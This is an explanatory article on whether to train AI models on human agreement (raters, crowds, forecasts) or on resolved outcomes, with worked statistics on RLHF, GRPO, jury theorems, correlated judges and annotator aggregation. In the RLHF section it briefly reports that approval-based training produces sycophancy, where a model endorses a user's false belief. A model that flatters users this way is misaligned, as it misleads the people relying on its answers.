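# Training AI Models Toward Human Consensus or Toward Resolved Outcomes

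## Agreement and outcomes as training targets

Developers train an AI model by comparing its answers with a target and adjusting the model so that later answers come closer. Some targets, called consensus labels, come from people, such as a majority vote, an average forecast or a market price. Others, called outcome labels, come from events or checks of correctness, such as an election result or a test that a program passes or fails. The two give the same answer on many questions, and the choice between them then depends mostly on cost. When they differ, a model learns something different from each. Forecasting shows the difference most clearly because people have to commit to an answer before the outcome is known.

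### Four targets in one question

*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) discusses a question from the prediction market Polymarket about whether, as of 12 December 2023, SpaceX would launch a spacecraft and return it from Earth orbit by June 2024. The paper gives the answer as yes, with a resolution date of 14 March 2024. Resolution is the moment when a question's answer is settled, and the rule for settling it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the crowd's forecast on 12 December was 0.60, while the evidence available that day supported 0.70.

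In this example, a developer could train a model to produce any of four things. The first is the probability people state, which is 0.60. The second is the answer people approve of, which has no fixed number because it is whichever answer a reader in December would have liked best, perhaps a confident "yes" with good reasons attached. The third is the warranted probability, 0.70, which the evidence supports regardless of what happens later. The fourth is the outcome of the event, which is 1.

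An event's warranted probability differs from its recorded result. Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, points out that the right forecast for rolling a six with a die is 1/6, yet the recorded result of any roll is 0 or 1. When a six does come up, a forecast of 1.0 scores better on that roll than the correct forecast does. Anyone can work out the 1/6 by counting the die's sides, but nobody ever observes the 0.70 for SpaceX, which Lee and colleagues call the "hidden probability". A developer who wants a model to produce that probability has to train the model on something observable, such as what people say, what they approve of, or what happened.

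In ordinary text, as in forecasting, what people say can differ from what is true. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose marking this difference in the training data. Their system would store most text as a record that someone claimed x, with the source and date. It would state x directly only for measurements, computations, proofs, and hypotheses whose truth the model has to estimate. They specify what the conversion must achieve but leave the algorithm for later.

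### Labels, rewards, RLHF and RLVR

In supervised training, the developer pairs each input (for example, a question and that day's news articles) with a label, which is the answer the model is trained to give. The developer then measures the model's error against the label and adjusts the model's internal weights to reduce it. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answer, a procedure gives that answer a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody has to write down the right answer, as long as there is a way to score the model's answers.

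Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) derives its scores from people. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, and their three steps became the standard recipe:

1. A team of about 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the model learned to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, over some 33,000 prompts. A separate model, the reward model, learned to predict which answer they would prefer.
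3. The language model answered further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning pushed the language model toward higher scores.

No person graded the answers in the third step. The reward model stood in for the contractors.

The reward model assigns each answer a reward r. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If the rewards are equal, this probability is 50%, and if A's reward is higher by 1, it is about 73%. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that comparisons can determine only the differences between rewards. A reward of 3 therefore means nothing by itself and only reflects how much people prefer that answer to others.

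The third step then maximizes this number, which can turn a modest majority among raters into a near-uniform habit in the model. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a flat "yes" on the SpaceX question to "about 70 percent", which gives "yes" a reward lead of about 0.41. Training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the model produced in the first step. With a penalty weight of 0.1 and a starting model that gives the two answers equally often, the best policy gives the flat "yes" about 98% of the time.

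Truth enters this process only so far as raters recognize and reward it. Often they do: on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. But raters reward other things too. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analyzed 29,347 ratings of AI answers by 1,396 people who had first stated how much they valued factuality, helpfulness and five other qualities. Length, formatting and refusal language, none of which the survey had asked about, tracked the ratings at least as strongly as text measures designed to match the stated qualities. (Those measures were crude stand-ins; a word count is much easier to get right than a measure of factuality.)

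The preference against expressed doubt is the most troublesome one for forecasting. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers. All five preferred a wrong answer without the hedge to the same wrong answer with it. When the hedge preceded the correct answer, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. A stock phrase of doubt is very different from a considered probability of 0.70, so the result does not apply directly to numerical forecasts, but it does suggest that training for approval would push a model's 0.70 toward a plain "yes". Training for approval also produces sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse a user's belief even when it is false.

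Some developers replace the human raters with a language model that judges the answers, which costs far less. The training target is still a judge's approval, and the change adds no information about actual outcomes.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses an external checker, which compares a mathematical answer with a reference, or runs a program against tests, and returns 1 or 0. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLVR as the dominant method for the final training of large reasoning models. A common algorithm for it is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model answers the same question several times. GRPO scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from that answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. In an example of Levy's, a model answers a hard problem 32 times and gets it right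 once. The correct answer's reward is about 5.6 standard deviations above the average, so training strongly reinforces that answer and slightly discourages each wrong one.

Liu and colleagues observe that RLHF and RLVR face different statistical difficulties. RLHF has to estimate what people want from noisy comparisons. RLVR has a cleaner reward, but it may rarely be positive, and it covers only a narrow part of what makes an answer good, leaving out qualities such as tact that have no checker.

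A developer can train a model on real outcomes either by waiting for events to happen or by using questions that have already resolved and hiding everything published after the question date. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) took the second approach with 5,120 questions generated from news. A separate model with access to later articles looked up what had happened, and the reward was a proper scoring rule (a score that is best in expectation when a forecaster reports the probability it believes). On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the model's Brier score, the average squared difference between its forecasts and the outcomes, fell from 0.247 to 0.179. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25, so the model was barely better than that before this training. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) trained on more than 2,100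 resolved Polymarket questions and let the model search for its own evidence.

### What squared error teaches

A short piece of algebra settles what a model learns from each kind of label. Fix an input x, and let Y be the label, which can vary between cases that look the same to the model. If the model answers f, its expected squared error is

E[(Y − f)² | x] = E[Y² | x] − 2f·E[Y | x] + f²

The derivative with respect to f is 2f − 2E[Y | x]. It is zero at f = E[Y | x], and the second derivative is positive, so this is the minimum. Squared error therefore trains a model to give the expected value of its label given its inputs. Berzal (2025) proves this in the same way in *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions*. Absolute error trains a model to give the median instead. If 70% of the outcomes are 1, the median is 1, so the model would answer "certain" every time.

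When Y is an outcome, coded 1 or 0, its expected value given x is the probability of the event, so the model learns that probability. A model trained on the crowd's forecast C instead learns E[C | x], its best prediction of that forecast. In the running example, the outcome-trained model approaches 0.70 and the crowd-trained model approaches 0.60. Both results assume ideal training, with plenty of data and a flexible enough model. Richard and Lippmann proved in 1991 that networks with enough trainable weights reach the class probabilities when trained on 0/1 labels with squared error or cross-entropy. *Introducing Conceptual Geological Information into Bayesian Tomographic Imaging* (2022) applies this result in geophysics. If x omits some of the evidence available at the time, the model trained on outcomes learns the probability given x rather than the probability given all that evidence.

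The two kinds of label therefore train the model toward the same prediction only if E[C | x] equals the probability of the event given x, meaning that the crowd is unbiased given the inputs the model sees.

Individual crowd forecasts can be wrong without misleading a model trained on them, as long as the errors cancel among events the model can't tell apart. If the crowd gives half of a set of launches 0.65 and the rest 0.75, and nothing in the inputs distinguishes the halves, the model learns 0.70. Errors that cancel only across different kinds of events can still mislead the model. If the crowd is ten points too low on rocket launches and ten points too high on elections, a model that can tell a launch from an election will learn both errors. Even a perfectly calibrated crowd, whose 60% forecasts come true about 60% of the time, can teach the model to ignore useful information. Suppose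 the crowd gives every launch 0.60, and 60% of launches succeed. A test report that the crowd ignores, but the model can read, splits the launches evenly into those with a 70% chance of success and those with a 50% chance. A model trained on the crowd's forecasts will predict 0.60 for both groups, while one trained on outcomes can learn to use the report.

More data does not solve these problems, because it brings the crowd-trained model closer to the crowd's forecast of 0.60 rather than the warranted probability of 0.70. Outcomes average 0.70 in expectation, but each one is a very noisy estimate of it. Lee and colleagues argue that the crowd's forecast is the better guide when there are few comparable questions, and that outcomes are better when there are many. In this example, a crowd that always says 0.60 has a squared error of 0.01 against the warranted probability. A single outcome has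 an expected squared error of 0.21, and the average of N independent outcomes has 0.21/N, so outcomes are better once there are more than 21 comparable launches. If the crowd were only two percentage points off, it would take more than 525 launches.

The same noise affects reinforcement learning. Suppose a model forecasts the SpaceX question four times, and each forecast's reward is its negative Brier score. The table shows each reward minus the group's average, as in the version of GRPO that Turtel and colleagues use.

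| Forecast | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no | Average, with yes 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.123 | +0.228 | −0.018 |
| 0.60 | −0.033 | +0.118 | +0.013 |
| 0.70 | +0.038 | −0.013 | +0.023 |
| 0.90 | +0.118 | −0.333 | −0.018 |

Because the answer was yes, the overconfident forecast of 0.90 gets the highest reward on this question, but over many such questions 0.70 gets the highest average reward. Dividing by the spread of the group's rewards, as the original GRPO does, would make 0.90 score highest even on average. The four rewards are closer together when the answer is yes, so the division gives those cases more weight.

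### What disciplines a consensus

Whether a crowd is biased depends a good deal on what happens to its members when they are wrong. A Polymarket share pays 100 cents if the answer is yes and nothing if it is no. A trader who puts the probability of yes at 0.70 when the price is 60 cents can buy, and if 0.70 is right, the expected gain is 10 cents a share (0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 60). The purchase also raises the price slightly. On average, traders who depart from the consensus make money if they are right to do so and lose it if they are not. This incentive is weaker on sites that use play money, and Lee and colleagues warn that markets with few participants may be noisier.

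Experts risk their reputations on predictions only when someone records how those predictions turn out. The clearest example is superforecasters, people with exceptional records on resolved questions. In a comparison that Lee and colleagues cite, superforecasters had a better Brier score (0.096) than the median forecast of the general public (0.121). Some of that gap must be due to talent, since keeping records identifies good forecasters as well as holding them accountable. Experts whose predictions nobody records are judged mainly by their colleagues, who form opinions long before the outcome is known.

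Paid raters usually never learn whether their judgments were correct. Employers check their work against other people's judgments. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes two standard screens, agreement with other annotators and agreement with experts. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) likewise finds that designers validate raters by their agreement with one another or with the designers' own "gold" labels. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Such a measure does not distinguish a careless rater from one who noticed something the others missed.

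The judgments themselves also seem unreliable. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that annotators did not notice when experimenters swapped their stated preferences. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Those verdicts therefore depended on which annotators were included, though the result doesn't establish which verdicts were right.

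None of this is an objection to using raters when their approval is what the developer wants. Coyne distinguishes raters who supply evidence about some fact from raters who have authority to decide, as representatives of a wider public, how a system should behave. If the question is which of two replies is more polite, or what a community finds offensive, people's views are the target, and no later event can prove them wrong. A question about a rocket launch, by contrast, has an answer that doesn't depend on what anybody thinks. For such questions, we need to know when training on agreement teaches a model to copy people instead of to be accurate. The algebra shows that, in general, this happens when the labels contain an error that the model can predict from its inputs. It doesn't show how often people's errors are of this kind.

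## When agreement among people is evidence of the truth

If people's errors were independent, a developer could make a consensus label as accurate as desired by asking more people. This is the best argument for training on agreement, and the mathematics behind it dates from the eighteenth century.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published a theorem about groups that choose between two answers by majority vote. It assumes that each voter has the same probability of being right, and that this probability is more than one half. It also assumes that the voters are independent, so that knowing whether one of them is right gives no information about the others. Under these assumptions, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group (keeping the number of voters odd to avoid ties), and the probability that it is right approaches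 1 as the group grows.

Suppose 11 people vote on whether a spacecraft will return from orbit by June, and each is right 60% of the time. The majority is right when at least six of them are, which has probability

Σ (k = 6 to 11) C(11, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(11 − k) ≈ 0.753

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of 11. With 101 voters the figure is about 98%. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 11 is right about 25% of the time, and adding voters makes it worse.

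The size of the majority matters too. Suppose yes and no are equally likely beforehand, and each of 11 voters is independently right 60% of the time, whichever answer is true. Each yes vote multiplies the odds of yes by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each no vote divides them by 1.5. A 7 to 4 vote for yes gives odds of 1.5³, or a probability of about 77%. A unanimous yes vote gives odds of 1.5¹¹, or a probability of about 99%. But if all 11 voters took their answer from one newspaper article, and such articles are right 60% of the time, the probability of yes after a unanimous yes vote would be only 60%.

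### Averages and diversity

For numerical estimates there is a related result that needs no premises about the people at all. Let x_1 to x_N be estimates of a quantity y, and let c be their average. Each person's error is x_i − y = (x_i − c) + (c − y). Squaring this and averaging over everyone gives

average of (x_i − y)² = average of (x_i − c)² + (c − y)²

The cross term vanishes because deviations from an average sum to zero. Rearranging,

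(c − y)² = average of (x_i − y)² − average of (x_i − c)²

The crowd's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the diversity of the estimates. For example, three forecasters might give the SpaceX launch probabilities of 0.45, 0.60 and 0.75 when the warranted probability is 0.70. Their squared errors average 0.025 and their diversity is 0.015. The crowd's squared error is therefore 0.010, which is the square of the gap between its average estimate of 0.60 and the warranted 0.70.

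The squared error of a crowd's average can therefore never exceed the average squared error of its members. The crowd can easily do worse than its best member, as here, where the third forecaster's squared error is only 0.0025. A more diverse crowd is also not always more accurate. Adding a fourth forecaster who says 0.10 would raise the diversity to 0.058, but it would also raise the average individual squared error to 0.109, and the crowd's squared error would grow about fivefold.

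Weak members greatly lowered a team's score in a contest between AI forecasting bots and professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best bots trailed the professionals by an average of 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain, while a team of all 274 bots trailed by 12.08 points.

### How many judges a crowd is worth

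Condorcet's independence premise is harder to satisfy than it looks. A secret ballot stops one vote from influencing another, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out, it doesn't make the votes statistically independent. Voters have heard the same witnesses, learned the same concepts and methods, and perhaps sat in the same hot room. If one voter is wrong, it is more likely that the shared evidence was misleading, and so that the others are wrong too. Language models used in place of human judges can share errors in the same way.

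The cost of correlation is easy to work out for averages. Suppose N estimates each have error variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation r. The variance of their sum contains N terms of σ² and N(N − 1) covariance terms of rσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

Var(average) = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)rσ²] / N² = σ²[1 + (N − 1)r] / N

An average of n independent estimates has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judges:

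n = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

With r = 0.3, ten judges count as 10/3.7, or about 2.7, independent judges. As N grows, n approaches 1/r, so no number of judges counts as more than about 3.3 independent ones.

| Correlation between judges | 10 judges count as | 100 judges count as | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
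| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

A correlation of 0.01 between labelers' errors would be almost impossible to notice in a panel of ten, but it halves the value of a panel of 100. At 0.3, a developer who pays for 100 labels per question gets little more information than ten would provide, and would probably do better to spend the money on more questions.

A bias common to everyone is a separate problem, and it can exist even when r is zero. Suppose each estimate is y + b + e_i, where b is the same for everybody and the e_i are independent with variance σ². The expected squared error of the average is then b² + σ²/N. If people are on average ten percentage points too low (b = −0.10) and σ is 0.20, the expected squared error is 0.014 with ten judges. With a thousand judges it is 0.01004, nearly all of it from bias. The correlation r doesn't include this bias because it measures how errors vary together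 around their mean.

On a single question, nobody can tell a constant bias from an error that people happen to share that day, because either one shifts everyone's estimate the same way and leaves the spread unchanged. With many unrelated questions, it is possible to tell them apart, because the day's shared errors raise estimates on some questions and lower them on others, while the bias always shifts them in the same direction.

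Majority votes have a similar limit. Votes based on shared evidence may be independent if we compare only cases where that evidence is the same. But in some of those cases the evidence is misleading, and people do worse than a coin toss. Suppose the evidence is sound in three quarters of cases, where each voter is right 70% of the time, and misleading in the rest, where each is right 30% of the time. Each voter is then right 60% of the time overall. The majority of 11 voters is right 71% of the time, compared with 75% for independent voters. With 101 voters, the majority is right 75% of the time instead of 98%, and a whole nation would do no better, since it would vote wrongly whenever the evidence misled it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore accepts Condorcet's claim that larger groups are more reliable but rejects the claim that huge ones are infallible.

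### Evidence that everyone counts

Shared evidence causes problems even when it is sound and everyone uses it sensibly. Suppose ten analysts estimate how many rockets a company will launch next year. All of them have read a public report, which gives a figure of 100. Each also has a private source, and the ten private figures average 120. All eleven sources are equally reliable, with independent errors of variance σ², and there is no other evidence.

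Each analyst gives equal weight to the public report and a private source, so the ten estimates average 110. Someone who could see all eleven sources would give each a weight of 1/11 and arrive at (100 + 10 × 120)/11, or about 118. The plain average gives the public report half the weight because every analyst has counted it. Its error variance is 0.275σ², about three times that of the best estimate. Any two analysts' errors have a correlation of 0.5 here, so the ten analysts are equivalent to about 1.8 independent judges, as in the table. No analyst has made a mistake, since each gave the best estimate they could from the two sources they had.

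The same problem makes an average of probabilities too close to 50%. Imagine ten forecasters who start from even odds and, after each seeing one clue, all say 60%, so their average is 60%. If they all saw the same clue, that is the right answer. If they saw ten independent clues, the combined odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the right answer is 98%.

One remedy is extremizing, which moves the combined forecast away from 50%. A common method converts each probability p to its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), averages these, multiplies the average by a factor *a* > 1, and converts the result back to a probability. For the ten forecasters at 60%, *a* = 2 gives 69% and *a* = 10 gives 98%. The right value depends on how much of their information overlaps. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, applied this method to forecasts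 of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people and found it more accurate than several widely used ways of combining forecasts. They estimated *a* from events with known outcomes, so a consensus label improved this way already draws on outcome labels. The forecasts alone would hardly have been enough to estimate *a*, since ten answers of 60% look the same whether the forecasters relied on shared or separate clues.

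Extremizing can also push a forecast in the wrong direction, because it moves the forecast away from 50% rather than away from the base rate. Suppose an event has a base rate of 10%, and two forecasters with separate clues each raise their estimate to 20%. Together the clues justify a forecast of 36%, but extremizing the 20% average by doubling its log-odds lowers it to 6%.

Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, identify the overlap directly by also asking people to predict the average of everyone else's answers. In the rocket example, an analyst whose own estimate is x expects the others' private figures to be about x too, and so predicts that their estimates will average (100 + x)/2. The ten predictions average 105. Whoever collects the answers can combine this with the average estimate, 110, to work out that the public figure was 2 × 105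 − 110 = 100 and that the private figures averaged 2 × 110 − 100 = 120. Reweighting the public and private figures gives 118.

Palley and Soll call this method pivoting, and in several studies they found it could be significantly more accurate than the plain average. It works without known outcomes, which makes it attractive for questions that will not resolve soon, but it requires people who can predict others' answers reasonably well and some idea of how reliable the public and private information is.

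Weighting the sources better does not remove a bias that they all share. If the report and all ten private sources are 20 launches too low, the improved estimate of 118 is also 20 too low.

### A shared error in forecasts of AI progress

Recent forecasts about AI show that groups that seem quite different can make the same error. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. By Todd's account, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

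Several of the forecasts come from 339 experts whom *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) compared with superforecasters and members of the public. One question was about FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. Another was about the longest software task that an AI model can complete 80% of the time, with length measured by the time a human expert needs. The median forecasts for that second question appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Todd supplies the results in the last column.

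| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 31% | similar to experts | 27% | 40% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2027 | 55% | similar to experts | 38% | 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2030 | 75% | similar to experts | 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Longest task, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |

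Other forecasts also underestimated the pace of AI. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies were at $100 billion by July. On the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after that survey closed in December 2025. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd dates the first such solution to September 2026.

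Experts can disagree widely and still nearly all be wrong in the same direction. Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the total variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between them, and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. Yet three quarters of the experts gave a median forecast of 70% or lower for FrontierMath at the end of 2027.

Some of the common causes can be identified. When the panel forecast what share of work hours generative AI would assist, the survey gave everyone a starting figure of 2%. The source of that figure later revised its estimates to a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. Most forecasters expected 4% by the end of 2025, roughly the level AI use had already reached a year earlier, and the actual figure was 5.7%.

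Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyzes a different survey with a similar flaw. The survey gave participants a combined annualized revenue of $4.7 billion for the leading AI companies, a figure that relied on OpenAI's numbers from August 2024. By December the total was about $6.4 billion. The outdated figure explains only part of the underestimate. Participants often assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, which would have produced at most $19.2 billion from the correct starting point, but revenue reached $30.4 billion.

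Todd suggests a broader cause. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the faster and slower trends, and the faster one continued. That one surprise could explain errors on many questions, which limits what we can learn from the record. The effective-number formula applies to questions as well as to judges. If the errors on six questions have a correlation of 0.6, an invented but plausible figure, the six count as 1.5 independent tests. A forecaster who is equally likely to be too high or too low would be too low on all six questions once in 64 times if the questions were independent, but half the time if they all depended on the same surprise.

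Scoring the forecasts in October 2026 also made underestimates easier to find, because a forecast for the end of 2026 or 2030 could already have proved too low, but most could not yet have proved too high. For example, Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 might turn out to be an overestimate. The misses were smaller on the questions about the end of 2025, which avoid this problem. The FrontierMath result of 40% fell just inside the median expert's range, which left a one-in-four chance of a score above 41%.

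These misses show that agreement among experts, superforecasters and the public was much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent opinions would have been. They do not alone establish that forecasters habitually underestimate AI. Todd's ranking of the groups also looks uncertain, since the superforecasters were about as accurate as the experts on FrontierMath and the task-length question.

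An earlier tournament somewhat strengthens the case for a lasting bias. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about risks to humanity, and 38 of the questions had resolved by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated AI's scores on three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters did worse than the experts on AI. However, its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that both groups expected too much progress on climate technology, so people do not always underestimate new technology. A model trained on such forecasts would tend to learn both errors, as in the earlier example of launches and elections.

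The direction of the error also depends on whose consensus it is. The survey that Epoch AI analyzed had 421 participants, recruited mostly through social media and a newsletter about AI. Many were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They forecast 88% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, and the result was 80.9%. Their forecast for a cybersecurity benchmark was 20 points too low. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

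## Inferring true labels from annotators who disagree

The forecasting errors above were discovered because the questions resolved, but most training labels are never checked against an outcome. A developer building a dataset of offensive comments or dog photographs usually pays several annotators (people who label examples) to judge each item, and then has to combine their answers into one label.

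### Majority vote

The simplest rule is to take the most common answer and break ties at random. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) tested this rule in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments. The researchers collected ten labels for each item in five language tasks, 21,690 labels in all, for $25.82, and compared them with expert labels.

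In one task, workers judged whether one sentence follows from another, as "Oil prices drop" follows from "Crude Oil Prices Slump". The majority of ten workers matched the expert label 89.7% of the time, while experts agree with one another on 91% to 96% of such pairs. In another task, workers chose the meaning of "president" in 177 passages. The majority differed from the expert label only once, by nine votes to one, and the majority was right, because the experts had labeled the president of Egypt as the head of a company. In a third task, workers rated the emotions in headlines. On average, the combined ratings of four workers agreed with the experts' ratings about as well as a single expert's did, but for fear, even ten workers agreed with the experts less well than a single expert did.

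A majority vote gives every annotator the same weight. That wastes information, because some of these workers were very accurate and a few answered almost at random.

### Weighting annotators by reliability

A developer who knew how reliable each annotator was could easily weight their votes, but measuring reliability seems to require the true labels. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a way to estimate both at once and applied it to errors in patient records.

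Their method gives each annotator an error table, which lists how often the annotator gives each answer for each true label. Suppose someone flags 60% of offensive comments and 2% of harmless ones. An "offensive" vote from this person multiplies the odds that the comment is offensive by 0.60/0.02 = 30. A "harmless" vote divides them by only 0.98/0.40, or about 2.5. The method starts with no tables and builds them up as follows:

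1. Take the majority vote as a first guess at each item's true label.
2. Compare each annotator's answers with the guesses, and fill in the error tables.
3. Use the tables to recompute the probability of each label for each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Step 3 is Bayes' rule. For a yes-or-no label,

odds of yes = (prior odds of yes) × Π P(annotator's vote | yes) / P(annotator's vote | no)

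where the product runs over the annotators and the prior odds come from the estimated share of yes items.

Take three annotators, Ann, Ben and Cal, who label 1,000 items, half of them truly yes. Ann is right 95% of the time and the other two 70%, on yes and no items alike, though the developer doesn't know this. On average, their votes would look like this:

| Votes | Items | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|
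| All three agree | 470 | 99% |
| Ann disagrees with Ben and Cal | 110 | 22% |
| Ben disagrees with Ann and Cal | 210 | 95% |
| Cal disagrees with Ann and Ben | 210 | 95% |

The developer sees only the first two columns. Ann disagrees with the majority vote on 110 items and Ben and Cal on 210 each, so Ann looks 89% accurate and they look 79% accurate. When Ann says yes and the others say no, the odds of yes are therefore (0.89/0.11) × (0.21/0.79)² ≈ 0.57, a probability of 36%. The majority label is still more likely, but the method now counts each of these items as only 64% of an error for Ann. After the recount, Ben and Cal's estimated accuracy falls to about 75%, and the probability that Ann is right rises to 46%. In the next round it passes 50%, and the method overturns the majority vote on these items.

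The estimates take many rounds to reach the true accuracies of 95%, 70% and 70%; Dawid and Skene call the algorithm "slow but sure". With these accuracies, when Ann says yes and the other two say no, the odds that the true label is yes are (0.95/0.05) × (0.30/0.70)² ≈ 3.5, or a probability of 78%. The final labels are right 95% of the time, compared with 89% for majority vote.

### The independence assumption

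The method can do this because it relies on a version of Condorcet's independence premise: given the true label, annotators err independently.

This assumption turns agreement into a measure of accuracy. If two annotators with accuracies p and q err independently on yes-or-no items, they agree at a rate g, where

2g − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

Ann agrees with Ben on 680 items and with Cal on 680, while Ben and Cal agree on 580. The left side is therefore 0.36, 0.36 and 0.16 for the three pairs. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2p − 1)² = 0.81 for Ann, so p = 0.95. (The equations also allow p = 0.05, with all three usually wrong. Starting from the majority vote steers the method away from that answer.)

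In this calculation, two annotators agree more often than chance only because both are often right. A shared misconception gives them another reason to agree. Suppose four of five annotators misunderstand the topic in the same way, which leads them to the wrong answer on 30% of items, whichever answer is right. Each of them also slips independently 5% of the time and gives the opposite answer. Each of the four is then right 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 68% of the time. The fifth annotator, an expert, is right 95% of the time.

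The Dawid–Skene method mistakes the four annotators' shared reading for the true label, so it estimates that each of them is 95% accurate and the expert 68%. When all four disagree with the expert, it calculates odds of about 61,000 to 1 that they are right, although the expert is right in 89% of these cases. Only about 70% of the resulting labels are correct.

Labeling more items would not help, because four excellent annotators and one mediocre one would produce the same votes. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) states more generally that if the errors of language models on a panel can depend on one another in any way, their votes alone can at best bound the truth.

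Even a few known answers would expose the problem. On 50 such items, each misled annotator would get about 34 right and the expert 47 or 48. Snow and colleagues used items with expert labels to fill in their workers' error tables. Across panels of two to ten workers, this raised accuracy by an average of 4.0 percentage points on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and by 3.4 points on putting events in order. Asking annotators to predict one another's answers, as Palley and Soll did, can also add information.

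Many datasets have no such check. *DAiSEE* (2016), a set of video clips labeled for how bored, confused, engaged or frustrated people look, uses the output of the Dawid–Skene method as its "ground truth". A model that matches those labels perfectly would reproduce any misreading of faces that most annotators share.

### Errors in benchmark tests

Researchers usually treat the labels in a test set as correct. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, checked the labels in ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. They had a model trained on other data predict each item's label, and flagged items where the prediction suggested the given label was wrong. Five Mechanical Turk workers then reviewed each flagged item, except in the two largest sets, where they reviewed a sample. A label counted as an error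 if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it.

About half of the flagged items were errors by this standard, which implies an average error rate of at least 3.3%. In ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the workers confirmed 2,916 errors among 50,000 test images, or about 6%. In 1,428 of these, most workers agreed on a different label. In another 597, both the old label and the suggested one were correct because the picture showed both things. In the rest, neither label fit or the workers reached no majority.

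The true rate is probably higher, since the model didn't flag every bad label. Experts who spent about a minute on each image found problems in 16% of the unflagged ones, which raises the estimate for ImageNet to nearly 20%. More than half of those extra problems were again images with two correct labels, so the dataset's rule of one label per image caused more of them than annotators' mistakes did.

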